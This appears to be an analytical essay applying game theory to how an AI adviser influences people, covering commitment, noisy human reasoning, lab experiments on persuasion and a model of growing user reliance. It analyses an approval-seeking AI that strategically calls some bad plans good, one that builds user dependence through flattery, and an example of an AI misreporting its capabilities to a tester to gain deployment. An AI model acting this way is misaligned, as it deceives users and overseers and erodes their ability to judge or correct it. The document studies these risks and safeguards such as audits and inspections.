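Kamenica (2019) describes persuasion as a third way to influence behaviour, besides changing people's incentives and making an action easier. The AI here makes no threats, offers no rewards, and doesn't mislead the person about how reliable it is, since they know exactly how often it lies. The AI clearly has power over the person in Dahl's sense, but it is hard to say that it has harmed them, at least compared with having no adviser.

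The person loses 0.3 per plan compared with having a truthful adviser. The AI knows which plans are good but uses that knowledge only to get approval. If the person was entitled to honest advice, perhaps because they paid for it, a truthful adviser is the more appropriate comparison.

The AI's influence can also harm other people even when the person's average payoff is unchanged. In the courtroom version, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so her average payoff is the same. Without the investigation, she acquits everyone, including the 30% of defendants who are guilty. With it, she convicts all the guilty defendants, but also another 30% of defendants who are innocent.

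The result depends on the person's other options. Suppose, as before, that they can inspect a plan for 0.1. Without an adviser, they would inspect every plan and accept 30% of them, for an average payoff of 0.2. If the AI calls a plan good and they are only 50% confident in it, inspecting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and accepting is worth 0, so they inspect. To get them to accept without inspecting, the AI has to make them 90% confident. The best it can do is call about one in 21 bad plans good. The person then accepts a third of all plans, only about 3 percentage points more than without the AI, and their average payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.27.

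The 60% acceptance rate also depends on the person breaking ties in the AI's favour. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) warns that a leader who wrongly assumes favourable tie-breaking can lose an arbitrarily large amount. Here, acceptance would fall from 60% to 0. If the person always rejects when indifferent, the AI has no best rule, because for any share below 3/7, a slightly larger share still below 3/7 does better.

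### What could commit a deployed AI

The most obvious source of commitment is that developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before people use it. A model with fixed weights responds to each input according to fixed probabilities. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), Garrido-Merchán notes that a learning agent can treat other agents as part of its environment if they are frozen, but not if they are learning at the same time. A person can therefore treat a frozen AI as part of their environment, provided the AI's instructions and other inputs don't change either.

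*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) instead treats advice from language models as cheap talk, on the grounds that they usually give it after receiving the relevant information and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

Both views are partly right. Commitment requires a fixed rule that users know. Frozen weights fix the rule, but users cannot read it from the weights. Freezing also doesn't determine which rule the AI ends up with. Suppose a developer trains an AI to win approval from simulated users. If the users always trust it, it will learn to call every plan good. If they learn alongside it, its messages may stop carrying information. It will learn to call three in seven bad plans good only if training accounts for how people would respond to each rule once they knew it.

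Some recent training methods use a leader and a follower, but the follower is usually another part of the system. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, in which the language model leads and the reward model, which scores its answers, follows. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one policy gives an answer, and a second policy sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. Neither method treats the user as a follower who knows the AI's rule.

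A developer could instead publish the rule. A developer is unlikely to announce that its AI lies about three in seven bad plans, but it could achieve the same effect with a lenient test that all good plans and three in seven bad ones pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples, such as a school that gives broad grades instead of exact marks. They also point to settings where outsiders enforce the commitment. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients.

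The AI could also describe its own rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, a 2025 paper on persuasion by language models, has the persuader explain during the conversation how its messages relate to the facts, so that no commitment is needed beforehand. This explanation tells the person what rule the AI is supposed to follow, but doesn't stop the AI from breaking it. An approval-seeking AI would gain by describing the rule above and then calling every plan good, so a person who knows its goal has no reason to believe the description.

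Evidence the person can check is more promising. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs tests and chooses which result to disclose, but cannot fake one. The receiver takes this selectiveness into account, and can still end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment. If the sender's goal is known and doesn't depend on the facts, this is possible only if silence leads to the outcome the sender likes least. The plan-approval example meets this condition, since a person who hears nothing rejects the plan.

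An AI with many users could also commit through its reputation. Suppose all users share a record of how accepted plans turned out, and would permanently stop listening if a previously truthful AI ever called a bad plan good. By lying once, the AI would gain 1 now and lose an average of 0.3 on every later plan. Honesty is therefore worthwhile if the AI always expects at least four more plans. If users don't share their records, the AI loses only one user's trust with each lie.

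Reputation is less effective at enforcing the partly honest rule, which gives the AI the most power, than at enforcing complete honesty. A single bad plan doesn't show that the AI broke the rule, because users expect half of the plans they accept to be bad. They would have to monitor how often the AI says "good", which should be 60 times in 100 plans, give or take 5. A few extra lies would be impossible to detect, but any extra lies would make users better off rejecting the plans the AI calls good.

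### Commitments that the person cannot see clearly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's action removes the advantage of moving first. In the game with top and bottom, suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's action that is right 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to play bottom in equilibrium, the follower would dismiss any report of "top" as an error and play right anyway, so the leader would do better to play top. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore the original one, in which the leader gets 2.

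*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that Bagwell's prediction depends on excluding randomised policies. In one equilibrium of the same game, the leader plays "bottom" about 98% of the time. The follower always plays "right" when the report is "bottom", and does so about half the time when the report is "top". The leader gets about 2.99, nearly as much as with a commitment that the follower can see perfectly. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players, in experiments on four versions of a similar game with reports of varying quality.

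A small observation cost may be a more serious problem for published policies. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action has even a small cost for the follower, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who already expects a particular action won't check it, so the leader has no reason to stick to it. This could apply to a long policy document that hardly any users read. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can keep its full value in a randomised equilibrium when the follower chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal.

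Developers can also replace a model without telling anyone. If the person believes the AI follows the partly honest rule but an update makes it call every plan good, acceptance rises from 60% to 100% and the person loses 0.4 per plan. People who suspect this will listen only if the published rule is more honest. If they think there is a 10% chance that any given message comes from an AI that calls everything good, they will stop listening when the published rule lets the AI call more than about 37% of bad plans good. If they think the chance is above 3/7, even a promise of complete honesty won't persuade them.

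*The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions, and remains free to choose within them, can end up with a lower payoff than in any equilibrium without commitment. A developer that binds itself on only some aspects of an AI's behaviour may therefore do worse than if it had made no commitment.

### When the person commits first

Suppose the person announces how often they will accept after each message, and the approval-seeking AI then chooses its rule. The AI will always send whichever message gets more acceptances, regardless of the plan. If the person accepts with probability a after that message, they get −0.4a on average, so their best option is to reject everything. Going first therefore gains them nothing if they can respond only to messages.

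The person does much better if they can observe the AI's rule and respond to it. They could commit to accepting the plans the AI calls good if its rule is completely truthful, and to rejecting every plan otherwise. The AI then gets 0.3 by telling the truth and 0 by following any other rule, so it tells the truth. In the mechanised graph, the person has replaced their own rationality relation with a different one. Mishra and colleagues' framework includes such interventions.

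| Who commits | What the AI does | Plans the person accepts | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Sends messages the person ignores | 0% | 0 |
| The AI | Calls three in seven bad plans good | 60% | 0 |
| The person, seeing only messages | Has nothing to gain from any message | 0% | 0 |
| The person, seeing the AI's rule | Tells the truth | 30% | 0.3 |

When the AI calls a share b of bad plans good and the person follows its advice, the AI gets 0.3 + 0.7b and the person gets 0.3 − 0.7b. These payoffs always add up to 0.6, so the two are effectively bargaining over b, and whoever commits first gets the result they want.

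*Information Bargaining* (2025) makes a similar argument about long-term persuasion, claiming that the sender's advantage comes from making the first proposal as well as from having private information. It tested this with language models as the players. Only two of the five models passed a preliminary check that their answers agreed with published theory, and those two behaved in persuasion much as they did in bargaining. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers selected the models for agreeing with theory.

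An individual may find it hard to keep such a commitment. If the AI lies about only one in seven bad plans, its advice is still worth 0.2, which the person would lose by rejecting everything. An employer or a regulator can be firmer, for example by forbidding staff to act on advice from any AI that has not passed an independent test of honesty.

An institution can also commit to inspections. Suppose it inspects one in ten of the plans the AI calls good, at a cost of 0.1 each, and the person rejects any that turn out to be bad. The AI would still gain from lying, because nine in ten of its lies would succeed. But if the AI also loses more than 9 each time an inspector catches it, perhaps as a negative reward in training, its expected gain of 0.9 from a lie is less than its expected loss, so it tells the truth. The inspections cost only 0.003 per plan on average, leaving 0.297 of the 0.3 that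 honest advice is worth. But once the AI is truthful, the inspectors never find anything, and the institution is tempted to stop inspecting to save money. If it does stop and the AI can adapt, the AI will start lying again.

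## How assumptions about human reasoning change the measured influence

An AI that commits to its rule can get a person to accept 60% of plans, but only if the person calculates the odds exactly and accepts whenever they are indifferent. In a mechanised game, assumptions like these are part of the rationality relation, which a modeller can replace without changing the plans, payoffs or information. Hammond and colleagues place almost no limits on this relation, and mention that it could even describe agents who minimise their expected utility.

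A mild change is to assume that people settle for a result close to the best. Suppose the person is content with any rule whose average result is at most 0.1 below the best, and knows that the AI calls every plan good. Accepting a share a of the plans lowers their average result by 0.4a, so they might accept any share from zero to a quarter, whereas the standard theory gives a single answer.

### Errors that become rarer as they cost more

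The *logit* rule gives a more definite prediction. It describes people who usually choose the better option, but sometimes slip, and slip less often when the difference matters more. The probability that they choose action a is

P(a) = exp(b × U(a)) / Σ exp(b × U(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff from a and the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to score goal-directedness. The number b measures the person's precision, and a higher value means fewer mistakes. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling b, so a value of b means little without the units of payoff.

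Someone who believes a plan is good with probability q gains 2q − 1 on average by accepting it, so they accept with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−b(2q − 1))). If the AI is truthful, q is 1 after "good" and 0 after "bad". The message effect is then

1/(1 + e^(−b)) − 1/(1 + e^b) = tanh(b/2).

The table shows this effect and how often the person accepts a plan. The last column applies when an approval-seeking AI can commit to any rule and the person knows which one it chose.

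| Precision b | Message effect of truthful advice | Acceptance with no adviser | Acceptance with a truthful AI | Acceptance with the AI's best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Perfect optimiser | 1 | 0% | 30% | 60% |

At b = 1, the two ways of measuring power give very different results. The AI's choice of message changes the chance of acceptance by 46 percentage points, yet a truthful AI raises overall acceptance by less than one point. Its advice raises acceptance of good plans from 40% to 73% and lowers acceptance of bad plans from 40% to 27%. Since bad plans are more common, the two changes almost cancel out.

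The rule that works best against a perfect optimiser is useless against anyone who follows the logit rule. Under that rule, the AI calls all the good plans and three in seven of the bad ones good. When it says "good", which it does 60% of the time, the person is exactly 50% confident and accepts half the time, whatever their precision. When it says "bad", they accept with probability 1/(1 + e^b). Total acceptance is therefore

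0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4/(1 + e^b) = 0.3 + 0.4/(1 + e^b).

A truthful AI gets 0.3/(1 + e^(−b)) + 0.7/(1 + e^b), which simplifies to the same expression. So the lies gain the AI nothing, however large b is, because a logit person chooses each option with probability 1/2 when the two are equally good.

An AI that allows for errors leaves a margin by calling fewer bad plans good. At b = 5, its best rule is to call about one in five bad plans good, so a plan it calls good has a 67% or 68% chance of being good. The person accepts 85% of those plans, and 38% of all plans. That is well below 60% but more than three times the 12% they would accept without the AI.

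In this case, being prone to error helps the person, because the AI has to be more honest with someone who might otherwise say no by mistake. Their average payoff is 0.13, while a perfect optimiser gets 0 when the AI uses the best rule against that optimiser. People who make many errors don't get this advantage. At b = 1, the person still loses about 0.04 per plan, because they accept more than a quarter of the plans that the AI calls bad.

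### When both sides make errors

A *quantal response equilibrium* applies this kind of noisy choice to every player. Each player makes errors and correctly anticipates how often the others make them.

If the approval-seeking AI cannot commit, its payoff from a message depends only on how the person reacts, not on whether the plan is good. Its errors are therefore the same for good and bad plans, and it says "good" equally often about both. Because the message carries no information, the person accepts as often as they would with no adviser, and the message effect is exactly 0 at every level of precision. So the finding that this AI has no power over an informed person doesn't depend on perfect rationality.

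The shared-goal AI is more affected. If it and the person both have a precision of 5, there are three equilibria, with message effects of about 0.985, 0 and −0.985, much as before. But if both have a precision of 1, the only equilibrium has a message effect of 0. The AI's errors make its messages less informative, so the person responds to them less. Errors then do less harm to the shared goal, so the AI makes more of them, and this continues until the messages carry no information. The same person would respond to a reliably truthful AI with a message effect of 0.46, so most of the loss here comes from the AI's errors.

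### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In an equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates the other's behaviour. *Level-k reasoning* instead assumes that each player reasons through a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on.

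A natural starting point for conversation is a level-0 AI that tells the truth and a level-0 person who believes it. If the AI is approval-seeking from level 1 upwards, the next steps are:

| Level | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Accepts the plans it calls good |
| 1 | Calls every plan good | Accepts the plans it calls good |
| 2 | Calls every plan good | Rejects every plan |

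A level-1 person trusts the AI because they expect it to be truthful, while a level-2 person has considered what the AI would gain by lying. The message effect is 1 for the level-1 person and 0 for the level-2 person (assuming the level-2 person would also reject a plan after an unexpected "bad"), so one further step of reasoning removes all of the AI's power. But a level-2 person will also reject the advice of an AI whose developer really has made it truthful, and lose 0.3 per plan, unless someone tells them about the rule and they believe it.

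With the shared-goal AI, the same starting point leads the AI to tell the truth and the person to trust it at every level, because truth-telling and trust are best responses to each other. Level-k reasoning thus avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, but only because the assumption about level 0 determines the outcome. If the level-0 AI chose its words at random, a level-1 person would ignore it.

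### Credulous people

A *credulous* person believes every message, however often the AI lies. In the mechanised graph, no arrow runs from the AI's rule to the person's, so the person behaves like a chance node.

Ben also accepts whatever the AI calls good, but out of habit. If good plans began to harm him and bad ones to help him, he would still accept the plans the AI called good, whereas a credulous person in his position would start accepting those it called bad.

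Real groups of users probably contain both credulous and careful people. Suppose a share s are credulous and the rest are perfect optimisers who know the AI's rule. Without commitment, the approval-seeking AI persuades exactly the credulous people, so overall acceptance is s in every equilibrium. With commitment, it can either follow the partly honest rule, which gets 60% acceptance from both groups, or call every plan good, which gets 100% from the credulous people and none from the others. Calling every plan good gets more acceptance overall only if s is above 60%.

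Below that threshold, the AI limits its lies so that the careful people keep listening. This also protects the credulous people, who break even on average instead of losing 0.4 per plan. The protection disappears if the AI can tell the two groups apart and give them different advice.

### When the two sides have different pictures of the game

People also go wrong because they misunderstand their situation, including what the other side thinks. A *network of influence diagrams* can represent this. Each block of the network is a complete multi-agent influence diagram that describes one way of seeing the situation (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014, *Networks of Influence Diagrams*). A special chance node represents which block an agent believes someone is using to make a decision. An agent can also have such beliefs about itself, so a person can allow for the chance that they might act out of habit when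 the time comes.

These networks distinguish an agent's *best response* strategy, which is what it should do given its beliefs, from its *actually played* strategy, which is what it will do. The actually played strategy may mix the best response with habits or rules of thumb, whereas game theory usually treats the two strategies as the same.

In Gal and Pfeffer's example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice decides whether to send a runner to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to call a pitch-out, which makes the runner easier to catch but gives the batter an advantage. Experts publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to call the pitch-out. Each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will simply obey the experts and a 30% chance that the other will choose a best response. In fact, both choose best responses.

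| | Alice steals, no experts | Alice steals, with experts | Bob pitches out, no experts | Bob pitches out, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's team is leading | 20% | 56% | 30% | 47% |
| Bob's team is leading | 80% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Neither manager defers to the experts, but the advice changes what both do because each believes the other might defer. When Bob's team is leading, the advice has the opposite of its intended effect. A model with only an adviser and one listener could not represent this kind of influence.

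An adviser can also be wrong about the person it advises. Suppose an approval-seeking AI that can commit to a reporting rule believes there is a 70% chance that the person is credulous. This is above the 60% threshold, so it calls every plan good. If the person is actually a perfect optimiser who knows the rule, they reject every plan, whereas a different rule would have given the AI a 60% chance of approval.

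Any such network can be converted into a single, larger influence diagram, and Gal and Pfeffer argue that the network's main advantage is clarity. They also report that a program based on such a network beat the top entries from a competition for automated rock-paper-scissors players, without knowing their strategies in advance.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) goes further and drops the assumption that everyone's beliefs come from a shared set of starting probabilities. In its *incomplete-information* diagrams, each agent has its own version of the game, beliefs about the other agents' versions, beliefs about their beliefs, and so on to any depth.

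In the paper's example, a human tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low. Its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the AI's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. The human's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The AI mistakenly thinks that the human can see only its report and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

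In the game the AI imagines, it should always report low capabilities, because the human would then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying it and would go ahead. In the real game, the human recognizes the lie whenever the AI's capabilities are high, and refuses to deploy it. The AI has the sign of its own influence wrong, since it expects reporting "low" to get a highly capable AI deployed, when that report prevents deployment.

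This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game. The incomplete-information model as a whole does have Nash equilibria, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider them too permissive. These equilibria require each agent to respond well to the others' policies, but not to believe that the others are acting sensibly. For instance, the conditions would still hold if the human the AI imagines acted at random.

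The alternative starts at the bottom of a finite chain of beliefs. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects honest reports. The AI then expects the human to deploy it only after a report of low capabilities, so it always reports "low". The human actually anticipates this, looks at the AI's true capabilities, and deploys it only if the report matches them. Each step requires only an ordinary best response. As with level-k reasoning, though, the result depends on what the modeller assumes at the bottom of the chain, and it is hard to know what an AI thinks a person thinks about it.

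### How people respond to persuasion in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested persuasion in a game very close to the plan-approval example. The figures here come from the 2019 working paper by Fréchette and colleagues.

A computer drew one ball from an urn of one red and two blue balls. A receiver guessed its colour and won $2 for being right. A sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a rule for choosing messages. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule, but the computer used the original rule anyway with a fixed probability. This probability, which measures the sender's commitment, was 20%, 80% or 100% depending on the session. The 384 participants, all New York University students, played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis covers the last ten.

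With full commitment, the sender should say "red" about every red ball and half of the blue ones. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect reasoner would make:

| Commitment | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

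The direction of the change supports the theory. Receivers also understood that an announced rule means little if the sender can break it. When the rule implied that the ball was probably red, they guessed red about 40 percentage points less often with 20% commitment than with full commitment.

But their guesses of red became more common gradually as the evidence grew stronger, instead of jumping at 50% as a perfect optimiser's would. A sender facing these receivers would have done best with a more honest rule, calling about 37% of blue balls red instead of half of them, which gives a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. The logit calculation predicts a shift in this direction, because a message that leaves people exactly undecided loses much of its persuasive effect.

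Most individual receivers, however, behaved as if they had a fixed threshold, guessing red only when their confidence exceeded it. The thresholds varied, so the average looked smooth. An adviser that knows each person's threshold could have more influence than one that doesn't. Suppose half the people in the plan-approval example accept a plan when they are at least 40% confident, and half only when they are at least 75% confident. With one rule for everyone, the AI can get at most 40% acceptance. If it tailors its rule to each person's threshold, it can get 0.3/0.4 = 75% from the first group and 0.3/0.75 = 40% from the second, or 57.5% overall. Fitting a logit model to the average would hide this gain.

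Many senders were poor persuaders too. With 80% commitment, about 46% of the observed strategies were close to the theoretical optimum, but in another 30% the sender said "red" for nearly every ball, both before and after seeing it. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*, because these senders acted as if nobody would hold them to their announcement. They gained little, since receivers could see the rule.

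In other sessions, senders could reveal the colour or withhold it, but could not lie. Theory also predicts a correlation of 0.50 here under full commitment. The actual correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.34 in the sessions that allowed lying. So a ban on false statements may help people considerably, even where theory predicts that it would make no difference to perfect reasoners.

A quantal response model that also allowed for different types of sender reproduced 70% to 80% of this gap. The estimated precision was 1.68 for receivers and 0.41 for senders in the sessions with lying and full commitment. These estimates aren't valid values for b in the plan-approval example, because they depend on how the researchers scaled the payoffs. Level-k reasoning explained less of the gap. Receivers could see the sender's rule, so they had little need to guess how far ahead the sender was thinking.

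The experiment is good evidence that people react to an adviser's incentives when they can see the adviser's rule on a screen and get feedback after every round. Users of an AI system rarely have either advantage. Earlier experiments without commitment, which Fréchette and colleagues review, often found that receivers were too trusting.

### Preferences and biases

A receiver who guesses red only when 70% confident might be misjudging the odds, which is a bias, or might dislike being fooled and be willing to give up some money to avoid it, which is a preference. The guesses are the same in either case.

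The logit model has a simple version of this problem. Suppose someone accepts 88% of the plans that a truthful AI calls good and 12% of those it calls bad. These rates fit a precision of 2 with payoffs of +1 for good plans and −1 for bad ones. They fit a precision of 4 with payoffs of +0.5 and −0.5 equally well, because only the product of precision and payoff affects the choice. They also fit a precision of −2 with payoffs of −1 and +1, which describes a person who wants bad plans but tends to pick the option they like less.

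Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into choices. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the person's actual preferences, because simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

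Take Ben, who accepts every plan the AI calls good, even though he knows that it says this about all of them. Three very simple explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he chooses perfectly.
- He wants to do the opposite, and he always chooses the worst option.
- He wants nothing, and his behaviour is a reflex.

Most people would say that Ben wants good plans but has fallen into a habit of deferring. This explanation has to describe both his goals and his habit, so it is more complicated than any of the three.

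More experiments would not settle which explanation is right, because they would show only how Ben behaves in new situations, and each explanation could account for the results. This doesn't affect Dahl's measure, which depends only on what Ben does under different conditions, since that is the same under all the explanations. But they differ on whether the AI is harming him. If he wants to accept everything, it does him no harm, but if he wants only good plans, he loses 0.4 on each one.

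One reply is that we can reasonably assume that people, despite their errors, are more likely to choose what they prefer. Then b must be positive, which excludes the person who wants bad plans. We can then infer from the acceptance rates of 88% and 12% that a good plan helps this person as much as a bad one hurts. Another is that we have evidence besides choices. Ben might say he regrets accepting so many bad plans, or might choose differently when he has time to think.

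Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions are necessary but cannot come from observation alone. Treating Ben's regret as evidence of what he really wants, rather than as just another behaviour, already requires a judgement about which parts of his behaviour reveal his preferences. They seem to be right, but an assumption that nearly everyone shares, such as that Ben would rather avoid bad plans, can still support a measurement of harm. Measuring harm is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as when someone follows an AI's advice about their career or relationships and says they are happy with the result.

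### Reporting influence across several models

No single model of the person is clearly right, so a modeller can calculate the AI's influence under several. The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to acceptance, compared with having no adviser. Every modelled person knows the AI's rule except the level-2 person, who works out what to expect by reasoning about the AI's motives.

| Person | Truthful AI | Also calls three in seven bad plans good | Calls every plan good |
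|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | +30 | +60 | 0 |
| Logit, b = 5 | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| Logit, b = 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous | +30 | +60 | +100 |

In every row, neither of the first two rules leaves anyone worse off than they would be alone, and a truthful AI never adds more than 30 points. The effect of the AI that calls every plan good is either 0 or 100, depending on the assumption about human reasoning, so a single estimate would be misleading without that assumption stated.

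Reporting only the highest value is cautious but not very informative, because including a credulous person always produces a high one. Estimating how common each type of person is would be more useful, but the average influence can still hide whether users are helped or harmed. Suppose that 20% of users are credulous and 80% follow the logit rule with b = 5. An AI that calls every plan good raises acceptance by 20 points, and a truthful AI raises it by 21. Users lose an average of 0.08 per plan with the first AI, and the entire loss falls on the credulous users. With the truthful AI, users gain an average of 0.33 per plan.

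## What the person can still secure as reliance on the AI grows

Anna weighs an AI's advice, while Ben follows it out of habit. As long as the AI is truthful, both gain 0.3 per plan on average. If it started working against them and they knew, Anna could go back to rejecting every plan and lose nothing, but Ben could lose up to 0.7 per plan. To describe this difference, a model must include what each person could still get if the AI acted as harmfully as it could.

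Oberman's model of an AI that can only give advice allows people to become more reliant on advice as they use it. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking. A year later they follow it turn by turn and couldn't find the route alone. They were free to ignore every instruction, and their goals never changed.

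### How reliance grows

Let e be the share of occasions on which the person does what the AI recommends. On the other occasions they do what they would have done without it. After each message, e changes as follows:

next e = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e).

Here d is the rate at which reliance fades, and h is how strongly the message builds it. A flattering message has a high h, while a plain answer might have an h of zero. The factor (1 − e) slows growth as e rises, because the person acts independently on fewer occasions.

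Suppose h is 0.1 for every message and d is 0.05. Starting from zero, e rises to 10%, then 18.5%, then about 26%, and eventually levels off at h / (h + d), or two thirds.

### Guaranteed value

The person's *guaranteed value* is the most they can be sure of getting at a given level of reliance, whatever the AI says:

W(e) = max over the person's policies of min over the AI's messages of the person's expected payoff.

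The person's policy covers only the occasions when they act for themselves, and it can't depend on the AI's messages. Oberman calls what they do on those occasions their fallback.

In the plan-approval example, the best fallback is to reject every plan, which is worth 0. The worst adviser calls only the bad plans good, so that the person accepts a bad plan whenever they follow its advice. Their guaranteed value for one plan is therefore

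(1 − e) × 0 + e × (−0.7) = −0.7e.

(This adapts the model slightly, because Oberman's person can see the state of the task, whereas here only the AI can see whether the plan is good.)

The guaranteed value is the same whichever AI the person actually has:

| What the AI does | Person's average payoff | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0.3e | −0.7e |
| Calls every plan good | −0.4e | −0.7e |
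| Calls only the bad plans good | −0.7e | −0.7e |

With a truthful AI, greater reliance raises the person's average payoff and lowers their guaranteed value.

To calculate the AI's power by Oberman's definition, the modeller compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs with and without the AI, and finds the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the plan-approval example, this difference is e, because the person never accepts a plan without the AI, and the AI could get them to accept a share e of all plans.

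The better a person's fallback, the more guaranteed value they lose by relying on the AI. If they can fall back on inspecting every plan, which is worth 0.2, their guaranteed value is 0.2(1 − e) − 0.7e = 0.2 − 0.9e. It falls below zero once they follow the AI on more than about 22% of occasions.

### When more reliance means less security

Oberman proves that if the AI can *echo* the person, guaranteed value never rises as e rises, whatever the person's payoffs. The AI can echo the person if, for anything the person could do, some message recommends it and leads to the same results. An AI with more influence can then copy one with less by using the extra occasions to recommend what the person was going to do anyway, so it can do at least as much harm.

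The danger of relying on an AI depends on what it is free to say. The echo condition is realistic for a language model that can say anything, but an enforced rule can break it. Suppose an auditor makes sure that the AI calls every good plan good and no more than one in seven bad plans good. The AI can then no longer tell the person to reject a good plan, and its worst possible advice is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per plan. The person's guaranteed value is therefore 0.2e, which rises with reliance.

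Oberman also sets an upper limit on the loss. If each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, the person's guaranteed value over the whole relationship is at most e / (1 − γ)² lower than what they could get alone, where the discount factor γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.9, following the advice on 5% of occasions (e = 0.05) could lower the guaranteed value by up to 5 out of a possible 10, because one bad step can ruin every later round. The limit is uninformative once e reaches 1 − γ, here 10%, because it then equals the largest possible total payoff. In the plan-approval example, accepting a bad plan doesn't affect later plans, so the loss is much smaller.

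### When building reliance pays

An AI may gain from making people more reliant even if nobody designed it to. In Oberman's model, the AI's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance gets c less approval than the most helpful answer, but people who rely on an AI question it less, so each unit of reliance adds an amount a to its approval in every later round. If reliance doesn't fade, building it pays only when

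γ > c / (a × h + c),

where γ now measures how much the AI values future approval.

With a = 1 and c = h = 0.1, the threshold for γ is one half. An AI with γ = 0.45 never builds reliance. An AI with γ = 0.55 builds it for two rounds, raising e from 0 to 19%, and then stops because each further message would add less now that the person follows more of its advice. As γ approaches 1, the final value of e approaches 100%.

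Oberman's main numerical example has slower growth, with h = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. The AI loses 0.1 by building reliance in the first round. In a 15-round session, it then gains 0.01 in each of the 14 later rounds, a discounted total of 0.097, which is less than the loss. One more round raises the total to 0.102, enough to make building reliance worthwhile.

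The AI's best policy changes suddenly, but the effect on the person is small at first. In a 16-round session, the AI sends only one message that builds reliance, and e reaches 1%. If the session never ended, the AI would send 64 such messages and e would reach about 47%. Fifteen rounds is the longest session in which the AI has no reason to build reliance, but that number has no special significance for real products because the parameters are illustrative. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, the longest such session would be two rounds.

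### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check reliance at launch, and limit each message's effect to the current e | Nothing, because every message passes | Reliance can grow without limit |
| Keep e below a fixed cap | Limits how far guaranteed value can fall | The AI may still gain by building reliance up to the cap |
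| Reset reliance at regular intervals | Removes the incentive to build reliance, if the intervals are short enough | Reliance can still grow quickly within a session |

The launch check fails because its limit on messages rises with the person's reliance. A fixed limit, checked every round, would work better. It would still miss the build-up of reliance, since an AI can flatter someone while recommending what they were going to do anyway. But it could catch the AI using its influence to change what the person did.

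In the plan-approval example, capping e at 20% keeps the guaranteed value at −0.14 or above. It is hard to say how anyone would enforce this cap, because e describes a person's behaviour, not a software setting. A reset is easier to picture, since it could mean wiping the AI's memory, but the model assumes that this also resets the user's habits. People remember an assistant they liked, and if they start each session already reliant, the reset achieves much less.

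Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm that has already happened. In Oberman's example, a person can fall into a bad situation that they can never leave. If they follow a hostile AI's advice 5% of the time, their chance of avoiding that situation for 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The model also holds the person's fallback fixed, though Oberman notes that unassisted ability can decline with disuse. Suppose the person inspects plans so rarely that the effort of inspecting one rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Inspecting is then no longer worthwhile, and their guaranteed value falls from 0.2 to 0 even if their reliance on the AI returns to zero.

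### A person who listens and still decides

The model allows only two responses to advice: following it or acting as if it had never been given. People often do something in between. A driver told to turn off the main road might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different detour. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages in this way always has a guaranteed value at least as high as someone limited to the two responses, but leaves open whether this value always falls as reliance grows.

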